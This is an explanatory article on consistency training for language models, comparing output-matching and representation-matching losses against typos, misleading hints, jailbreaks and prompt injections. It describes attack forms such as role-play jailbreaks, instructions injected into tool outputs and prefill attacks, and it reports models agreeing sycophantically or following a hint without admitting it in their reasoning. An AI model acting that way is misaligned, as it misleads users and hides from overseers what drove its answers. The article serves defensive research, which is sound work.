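# Consistency training against input perturbations in language models: matching logits versus matching representations

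## Perturbed inputs and the idea of training for consistency

A large language model takes a text prompt and produces a continuation. People can word the same request in many ways, and a reliable model would give the same answer to all of them, but current models often do not. Consistency training is a family of fine-tuning methods meant to fix this by training a model to treat an altered prompt the way it already treats the original. The methods differ mainly in what they match between the two prompts. Some match the model's outputs, such as the scores (logits) from which it picks its next word. Others match its representations, the internal states it computes on the way to an answer. Only experiments can show which approach protects better, against which alterations, and how much each one harms performance on ordinary prompts.

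*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an illustration: "Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?" One user may mistype "explains" as "expkains", and another may add "I think the answer is B". Neither change affects the physics, so the correct option stays the same.

Yet both kinds of change can alter a model's answer. In one case from Zhu and colleagues, typos in a school arithmetic problem changed a correct answer of 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 about the effects of an oil spill. Without a hint, the model wrote that oil reduces the available nutrients and chose A. With a hint toward B, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients, and chose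 B without mentioning the hint in its reasoning.

The original prompt is the clean input. The perturbed input is the same request after a change that should leave the right answer alone.

### Noise, misleading cues and attacks

Ordinary noise is accidental variation in how people write, such as typos, synonyms, paraphrases, stray spaces or a different layout for the answer options. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort typos into replaced, inserted, deleted and transposed letters, and generate them by imitating the mistakes people make on a real keyboard.

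Researchers need to check that a change preserves the right answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A language model judged 2,400 altered questions by this rule and rejected five, including one where an edit had broken up the phrase "greater than". Other edits fail the rule by design. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of these", and accuracy fell steeply on most of their benchmarks. But that edit removes the original answer from the list, so the model should respond differently.

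Misleading cues are additions to the input that point toward a wrong answer. Their best-studied effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view even when it is false.

Hostile text comes from someone who wants the model to misbehave. A jailbreak takes a request that the model would normally refuse and surrounds it with other text, such as a role-play, to get the model to answer. A prompt injection plants instructions in the model's input to make it carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. In these cases the "right answer" is a behavior, either refusing the harmful request or sticking to the user's task.

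*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as one problem, since in both the model does the right thing until an irrelevant cue appears. The analogy to typos is useful but limited, because an attacker can keep rewriting the cue until it works.

### How much ordinary noise still costs

Noise still lowers the scores of strong models. Zhu and colleagues changed one character in 10% of the words across four benchmarks. Keyboard typos reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with extended reasoning switched on. They tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, which is enough to establish the drop but makes the gap between the two settings less certain. Fillers such as "um" did almost no harm to the open models they tested.

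Some of the loss on arithmetic may reflect changed problems rather than model errors, because a typo in a numeral usually produces another valid numeral. In the open models, correct answers turned wrong 77% of the time when a letter-swapping typo hit a numeral and 33% otherwise. Zhao and colleagues therefore prevent their typo generator from altering numbers. They still found that typos in 10% of words lowered the scores of instruction-tuned open models by between 3.7% and 9.9% in relative terms. Altered digits are also unlikely to explain the 23-point drop for GPT-5.4 with reasoning on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference.

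Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of input changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions, making them easier. Claude was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, but the worst word-level changes still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning.

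Other figures vary widely. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports losses of 0.9 to 4.0 points across six models from heavy keyboard typos in French, while *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding of gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

Some of the spread comes from how a test collects answers. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of each question. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 59% to 46% when it had to answer in a single token. When models could answer freely, the effects shrank and mostly lost statistical significance. A loss of several points from typos in current models seems well supported, but the largest reported drops probably reflect the test as much as the model.

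### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a misspelled one tends to break into odd fragments. In the arithmetic problem above, typos lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the residual stream $h$:

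$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix in content from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits $z_i$, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

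$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model is trained to predict every next token, so a mask hides the later text, which would reveal the answer. The placement of a hint therefore matters when matching internal states. A hint before a question can change the residual stream at every token of the question, even though those tokens are identical in both prompts, while a hint after the question leaves the states at those tokens unchanged and affects only what follows.

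Zhu and colleagues used these parts to study how typos reduce accuracy. They ran misspelled arithmetic problems through four open models and replaced parts of the computation with those from the clean input. Restoring only the clean attention pattern made accuracy significantly worse in three of the four models. Restoring the clean token vectors as well recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four. The experiment covered 100 problems per model, and swapping values at run time is cruder than training, which can also adjust the rest of the network. Still, the results give reason to doubt that matching one internal quantity will always help.

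Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each step computes a loss, a number that is high when the model is far from the desired behaviour, and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 correction, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

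### The consistency objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general formula that covers most of these methods. In the version with one clean and one perturbed input, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(\tau(x))\big) \big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $\tau$ a perturbation, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The function $f$ selects something the model computes, $d$ measures the distance between the two results, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and perturbations.

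The designer has to choose the perturbation $\tau$, the quantity to match $f$, and the distance $d$. The perturbation determines which changes the model learns to disregard, so training on typos does not guarantee robustness to jailbreaks. In output matching, $f$ is an answer or a distribution over next tokens, while in representation matching it is an internal state. The distance has to suit $f$. For example, it can be a divergence for next-token distributions or a squared difference for internal state vectors.

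Many methods also compute $f_\theta(x)$ for the clean prompt only once, with a frozen copy of the original model (the reference model), and train only the response to the perturbed prompt. If both responses could change during training, the model could lower the loss by giving every prompt the same answer.

The formula contains no correct answer. Ordinary supervised training on perturbed examples requires someone to supply the right response $y$ for each perturbed prompt, and the loss measures how far the model's response is from $y$. These labels take effort to write, and Irpan and colleagues point out that they become outdated, because the developer's guidelines may change after the responses are written or the responses may come from an older and weaker model. In consistency training, the current model generates the target. The target is therefore only as good as the model's clean behaviour,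 whereas a label can also correct the model on questions it gets wrong even in their clean form.

Adversarial training differs in where the perturbation comes from. It solves a problem of the form

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tau \in T}\; \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x, \tau)\Big]$$

Adversarial training searches an allowed set $T$ for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, trains against it, and searches again as the model changes. The search makes training slower and more complicated. Plain consistency training averages over a prepared collection of perturbations, which takes less compute but doesn't establish how the model will perform against attacks outside that collection. The two ideas can be combined by replacing the loss inside the search with a consistency distance.

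### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed questions that a model answers correctly, and accuracy under perturbation is the share it answers correctly when those questions are perturbed. Researchers usually measure a defence's harm to ordinary performance by how much clean accuracy falls after training. Clean accuracy does not predict accuracy under perturbation very well. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared how well 41 models work out what a user's message asks for. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy on the benchmark used for the typo test, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

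The main measure for attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked prompts on which the model does what the attacker intended. ASR depends heavily on the attacker. A fixed list of jailbreaks is an easier test than an adaptive attacker, one optimised against the defended model. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for instance, the attacker is a language model that learns by trial and error to write injections against one target.

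The corresponding drawback is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues measured ASR on about 3,100 attacked prompts but over-refusal on only 191 harmless ones, so their estimates of over-refusal are much less precise than their estimates of ASR. Their automated judge recorded only whether the model refused, so a useless answer counted as an answer.

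The agreement rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer to the clean and the perturbed input, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model gives the same answer on 90% of questions, its accuracy on the two versions can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Similar accuracy does not imply high agreement, however, because errors gained and errors lost can cancel out.

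Agreement does not measure the quality of the answers. As Africa and Mani put it, "consistency is not the same as correctness". The made-up example below compares an ordinary model with one that always answers "A".

| Question | Right answer | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, perturbed | "Always A", clean | "Always A", perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | A | A |
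| 3 | B | B | D | A | A |
| 4 | D | D | D | A | A |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The ordinary model gives the same answer before and after perturbation on three questions out of four, while the useless model does so on all four and loses no accuracy. Attack metrics can mislead in the same way. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero and perfect agreement, and only the over-refusal rate reveals the problem.

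## The losses, from sampled answers to hidden states

Each loss below compares a reference model with frozen weights $\theta_0$, run on the clean prompt $x$, to a trainable copy with weights $\theta$, run on the perturbed prompt $x'$. The copy starts with the same weights, so at first any difference between the two runs comes from the perturbation alone.

### Training on a sampled answer

Chua and colleagues introduced Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), the simplest form of output matching. It has four steps:

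1. The reference model answers the clean prompt. Chua and colleagues sampled from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.0, which means picking each token with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it.
2. The researchers add a misleading cue to the prompt. Theirs was a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct, in 64 paraphrases and at varying places in the prompt.
3. They pair the perturbed prompt with the clean answer.
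4. They fine-tune the model on these pairs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on text.

If the answer $y$ has $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the clean answer a higher probability. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the clean answer's earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones. For the oil-spill question, BCT trains GPT-3.5 to repeat its original reasoning and choose A, although the prompt hints at B.

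The random choice in step 2 means the hint is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused in clean form and answered in attacked form, because a bad answer to the clean request would be a poor training target. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

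Training a model on its own answers can change its behaviour even when the prompts contain no hints. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control model on clean prompts paired with clean answers. Comparing BCT with this control, rather than with the original model, isolates the effect of the consistency objective.

BCT raises the probability of the good answer and has no separate term for the bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Irpan and colleagues treat as a variant of BCT, uses both. Call the answer to the clean prompt $y^+$ and the answer to the perturbed prompt $y^-$. The DPO loss is

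$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid x')} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x')}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid x')}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the bracket. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the good answer becomes less likely. This happens, for example, if training halves the probability of the good answer and cuts that of the bad answer to a tenth. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single gradient step can lower both probabilities in this way when the two answers respond to similar weight changes and the bad one responds more strongly. DPO is therefore a weaker guarantee of clean behaviour than its use of clean answers suggests.

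### Matching the whole distribution

A sampled answer records only one token per position. If the reference model gave 60% to A and 38% to B, the sample contains A or B but doesn't show how close their probabilities were. Distribution matching keeps all the probabilities.

The most literal way to match logits is to add up their squared differences over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{logit}}(\theta) = \sum_{v} \big(z_v(x') - z_v(x)\big)^2$$

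This loss penalises some differences that have no effect on the output. The softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, yet the loss between them is 75. The loss also gives a very unlikely token the same weight as the most likely one. A divergence between probabilities avoids both problems.

Write $q$ for the reference model's next-token distribution on the clean prompt and $p$ for the trained model's on the perturbed prompt. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has two directions:

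$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{p_v}, \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

All three are zero when the distributions agree. The example below compares their values for two kinds of error on a three-token vocabulary.

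| Distribution | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, clean prompt | 60% | 38% | 2% | | | |
| Narrow model, perturbed prompt | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Leaky model, perturbed prompt | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Forward KL weights each token by its clean probability, so it is large when the trained model gives very little probability to a token that the reference model often produces. It is higher for the narrow model, which gives B almost no probability. Reverse KL weights each token by the trained model's probability, so it is large when that model produces tokens that the reference model almost never would. It is higher for the leaky model, which puts 35% on C. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly the same for both models.

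The choice could matter for safety. Suppose C is the first token of a compliant reply to a harmful request. The leaky model would then begin such a reply about a third of the time, yet still have the lower forward KL.

KL can also become infinite, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the other allows. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but zeros arise when the two runs have different options. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents to act the same way when their software tools get new names or descriptions, and some tools exist only in the perturbed version. The method replaces their zero reference probability with a small constant. Jensen-Shannon doesn't need this constant because it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

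BCT is closely related to forward KL. The average cross-entropy over answers sampled from $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\big[-\ln p_v\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q)$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy of the clean distribution, does not depend on the trained model. With enough samples at temperature 1.0, BCT and forward KL have the same minimum. A single sample can mislead, though. If it happens to be A, the narrow model's loss is 0.04 and the leaky model's is 0.92, the opposite of their order under forward KL. Only the occasional B, which costs the narrow model 3.91, corrects this.

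Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, removes the correction. Every target would then be A, and the loss would keep falling until the model gave A all the probability. Dhouib and colleagues similarly argue that supervised fine-tuning in general pushes probability toward the target token without preserving the alternatives. They found that it moved a model's distribution on harmless questions much further than forward KL did.

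RAISED applies forward KL at every token the model wrote while carrying out a task with software tools. The perturbation is an instruction injected into a tool's output. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so RAISED keeps the probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens at each position and pools the rest into one bucket. The bucket usually holds around 0.001% of the probability, so the approximation introduces very little error.

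Some methods combine a divergence with labelled data. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, worked on commands to voice assistants, where the model has to identify the user's intent and details such as the time of an alarm. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{perturbed}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

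The terms $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{perturbed}}$ are cross-entropies against the correct labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs, and the constants $\lambda$ weight the terms. Because it uses labels, this loss can also correct the model's mistakes on clean inputs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* adapts the loss to prompt templates. No template is treated as the clean one, so the method averages the divergence over every pair of templates.

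### Fixed answers and fresh answers

A per-token divergence compares the two runs' predictions at each token of the same answer. Most methods so far use a fixed answer that the reference model generated in advance. In on-policy training, the current model instead keeps generating new answers to the perturbed prompts and learns from those.

The divergence between whole answers breaks down into per-token terms. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over complete answers,

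$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The partial answers $y_{<t}$ must come from $P$, the first distribution in the KL divergence. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies this rule to a reverse KL loss, where $P$ is the current model on the perturbed prompt. The sum is exact only if the partial answers are freshly sampled from that model, and a fixed answer gives an approximation. For forward KL, $P$ is the reference model on the clean prompt, so fixed answers sampled from that model are the right ones to use.

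Training on fixed answers only teaches the model to continue answers that begin well. It doesn't cover what to do after an attack gets the model to open with "Sure, here is how". On-policy training can cover such situations, but it requires the model to generate text throughout training.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* uses both approaches. To score a fixed response, it renames the tools in both the prompt and the response, so each decision stays at the same position. In fresh responses, decisions may fall at different positions, so it computes the average distribution over actions for a group of responses to the original prompt and compares it with the average for a group of responses to the perturbed prompt.

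Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match something coarser than tokens. They object that BCT trains the model to reproduce every word of the clean answer. A clean answer never mentions the hint, so BCT also discourages the model from admitting that a hint influenced it. Their method samples many answers to each prompt and counts how often the model shows one chosen behaviour, such as picking the suggested option. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer to the perturbed prompt by

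$$r_i = -(\hat{p}_{x'} - \hat{p}_{x})(T_i - \hat{p}_{x'})$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}_{x'}$ and $\hat{p}_{x}$ are its observed rates on the perturbed and the clean prompt. If the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it, an answer that picks it gets a reward of $-0.21$ and any other answer gets $+0.14$. The wording doesn't enter the reward.

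Rate matching had a significant effect with 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But rate matching sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all, while BCT used only one clean answer for each of its 2,048 training questions.

### Matching the residual stream

Irpan and colleagues introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT) after an experiment without training. They recorded the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on clean multiple-choice questions. They then gave the model the same questions with a misleading hint and overwrote its residual stream with the clean values at every layer and prompt position. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

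ACT trains the model to produce the clean values by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|L|\,|S|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \sum_{t \in S} \big\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x') - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big) \big\|^2$$

The vector $h_{\theta,\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, $L$ is the set of all layers, and $S$ is the set of tokens to compare. The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. The loss covers only the prompt, so ACT needs no answers.

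The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, marks the clean vector as a constant. Without it, each training step would also pull the clean side toward the perturbed side. Stop-gradient changes the direction of the update but not the value of the loss, as *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* points out for its own objective. Computing the clean vector with the frozen weights $\theta_0$ keeps the target fixed across steps. If the vector came from the current model, every update would shift the target for the next step even with stop-gradient, because both prompts would pass through the same weights.

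Irpan and colleagues first tried to match every token position, which "led to divergent behavior". This may be because the longer prompt contains tokens with no counterpart in the shorter one, so training would force the state at a word of the hint to equal the state at an unrelated word. Training became more stable when they limited $S$ to the shared suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts.

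The length of the suffix depends on where the perturbation is. If a hint precedes the question, the suffix contains the whole question. If hostile text comes last, the suffix contains only the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's turn. The jailbreaks in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* reword the entire request, which leaves a suffix of about six tokens. These tokens can still matter because they come after all of the hostile text, and the model predicts the first word of its answer at the last one.

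ACT does not constrain the hint's own states, and the model can still attend to them when it writes its answer. Irpan and colleagues give this as one possible reason why even complete overwriting stopped at 86%.

The ACT loss has a weight of 0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT. This value worked well across model sizes, and the paper reports that even small gradients from activations can change behaviour a great deal. The ACT loss is also much larger before weighting. If a vector of 4,096 numbers differs from its target by 1 in each, the squared distance is 4,096, while the cross-entropy of a token is rarely more than a few units. The weight reduces 4,096 to about 0.4.

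The factor that scales the ACT loss probably isn't universal. Irpan and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This cancels most of the effect of scaling a whole loss, so the factor should matter most when ACT shares a training step with another loss. When they combined ACT with BCT, they suspected that ACT's small weight had let BCT dominate.

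### Lining up tokens after a typo or paraphrase

Representation matching requires knowing which tokens in the two prompts correspond. Adding a hint usually leaves the question intact, but a typo can split one token into three and shift every token after it. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) calls position-by-position comparison unreliable for perturbations that change the tokenization.

Using the shared suffix avoids the problem by counting positions from the end. The suffix still covers most of the text when the typo is near the start of a question, but only the template markers when the typo is in the last word.

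*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses character positions instead. A tokenizer can report which characters each token covers, and the method uses this record to pair the tokens in the content that the prompts share. With a typo, this mapping could pair every word except the misspelled one. It helps less with a paraphrase, which may keep few of the original words and put those in a different order.

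Another option is to compare hidden states while the model reads the answer. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) covers typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, and has the model read the same reference answer after each version of the prompt, so the answer tokens are identical and line up automatically. The method splits the answer at punctuation and averages the hidden states within each segment, so it can give more weight to a segment that states a conclusion than to a minor one.

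Output matching with a fixed answer lines up in the same way. Qiang and colleagues' paraphrases produced outputs of different lengths, so they averaged the distribution over all output positions and compared the two averages. Averaging discards word order, so two outputs with the same words in a different order can look alike.

Matching internal states over the prompt does not help against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely". The prompt is the same with and without the attack, so its tokens align exactly. Each position's internal state depends only on the text up to that point. Gautam and colleagues point out that the states over the prompt are therefore identical, so ACT and similar losses have no difference to correct. The difference appears only in the answer, where output matching operates.

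### Matching MLP activations and attention

Gautam and colleagues proposed two losses that each target one component of the transformer instead of the whole residual stream.

MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) looks inside the MLP. In many current models, the MLP multiplies its input $u$ by two matrices that expand it into a longer vector, combines the results and then shrinks the vector again. MLPCT compares the expanded vector

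$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,u) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,u)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}$ passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Researchers often interpret the entries of $a$ as features that the MLP has detected. With $a$ from the clean prompt and $\tilde{a}$ from the perturbed one, the loss over $n$ shared tokens is

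$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLPCT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\tilde{a}_{\ell,t} \cdot a_{\ell,t}}{\|\tilde{a}_{\ell,t}\|\,\|a_{\ell,t}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The loss is zero when they point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ.

Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) compares where the model looks. Each layer has $H$ attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. For head $k$ at token $t$, the weights form a row $A_{\ell,k,t}$ that adds up to one, so the same divergences apply to it as to next-token probabilities:

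$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AttCT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|L|\,H\,n} \sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(A_{\ell,k,t}(x),\, A_{\ell,k,t}(x')\big)$$

A perturbed row can also put weight on the added text, which has no corresponding positions in the clean row. An implementation has to either leave those positions out or treat their clean weight as zero. If it uses zeros, KL divergence could become infinite, but Jensen-Shannon divergence would stay finite.

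Both methods train LoRA corrections on the attention matrices and leave the MLP weights frozen. MLPCT can therefore lower its loss only by changing what attention passes to the MLP. Irpan and colleagues likewise trained only the attention parameters for both BCT and ACT, to save memory.

### Which design choices matter

Gautam and colleagues tested variants of both losses by training Gemma 3 4B for one pass over 4,000 prompts containing misleading hints. They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggests it. Before training, the rate was 0.532 in the MLPCT tests and 0.517 in the AttCT tests.

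| Design choice | Setting | MLPCT, rate after training | AttCT, rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices trained | Query and value (default) | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| | Query, key and value | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| | Query, key, value and output | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Layers in the loss | All (default) | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| | Last half | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| | Last quarter | 0.108 | below 0.001 |

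Query and key matrices determine the attention weights, while value and output matrices determine what content attention moves. MLPCT did best when training could change all four. The evidence for AttCT conflicts. Training all four raised the rate in the table but lowered it on a separate held-out test, from 0.023 to 0.014. Differences this small may be noise.

MLPCT also did best with every layer in the loss, whereas AttCT did slightly better with only the last quarter. In a related test of ACT on Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues found that the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 64% of the time when they updated all the layers and 60% when they updated only the second half.

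The choice of distance made the largest difference for MLPCT. The rate was 0.070 with cosine distance, 0.094 with smooth L1 (which grows more slowly than a square for large errors), and 0.164 with mean squared error. The worst result, 0.358, came from scaling the vectors to length one before taking the mean squared error. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about magnitude, but cosine distance discards magnitude too, and for vectors of length one, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. The gap must have another cause, perhaps that averaging over thousands of MLP features makes the loss tiny.

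For AttCT, the researchers compared seven loss functions over 5,000 training steps. Losses based on squared error reached the hundreds, while those based on Jensen-Shannon stayed near 0.01 and converged most smoothly. They chose Jensen-Shannon for its stable training curve, so the comparison doesn't show that it defends better than the alternatives. Changing the layer weights had little effect on either method, and raising the LoRA rank had little effect on AttCT.

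### The clean anchor

A consistency loss on perturbed prompts does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on clean ones. The same weights process both, so training can damage answers to clean prompts while improving answers to perturbed ones. A clean anchor is an extra loss term that holds the model to its original behaviour on harmless, unperturbed prompts.

Chua and colleagues used an early form of it, in which half of the training examples were ordinary instructions with answers that GPT-3.5 had written itself. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, the trained model scored 8.41, against 8.35 for the original. Without these examples, the score fell to 8.25. BCT remained almost as effective when its examples made up only 2% of a larger training set and the rest was ordinary data.

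*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* writes the anchor as a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmful}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmful}}$ is the BCT or ACT loss on attacked prompts. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}}$ is the same loss on a harmless prompt paired with itself, and $\lambda$ was 1 or 2 in the ACT runs. With ACT, the benign term starts at zero because the trained and reference models are initially identical, and it grows only if training changes how the model processes harmless prompts. Adding the benign term recovered lost performance, especially for BCT.

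RAISED needs no separate anchor term, because each training example presents either the clean or the injected version and both have the same clean target. However, this anchors the model only on the kinds of task in the training set.

An anchor can also weaken consistency training. Gautam and colleagues alternated AttCT with a KL loss that tied the model to its original outputs on general instructions. The held-out biased reasoning rate rose from 0.023 to 0.102 at the lower of the two ratios they tried, and to 0.279 at the higher. They had added the anchor to fix incoherent text that turned out to come from an unrelated bug. Their anchor acted on outputs and the main loss on attention, so the result may not apply to an anchor that uses the same quantity as the main loss.

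### What each loss costs

Most of BCT's extra computation goes into generating answers. For reasoning models, the targets in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* include the full chain of thought, with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 8,192 tokens in total. The model generates these targets once, but every training pass processes them again. ACT processes only the prompt, so each step takes less computation, but it took more steps. It ran for up to 70 passes over the data, while most BCT runs took four to six.

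The clean activations used as targets can be saved in advance or recomputed at each step. The same paper computes them once and saves them, so each ACT step needs a single forward and backward pass. Gautam and colleagues run the clean prompt again at every step with the LoRA correction switched off, which turns the trained model back into the reference model. This adds a forward pass but avoids storing activations or a second copy of the weights.

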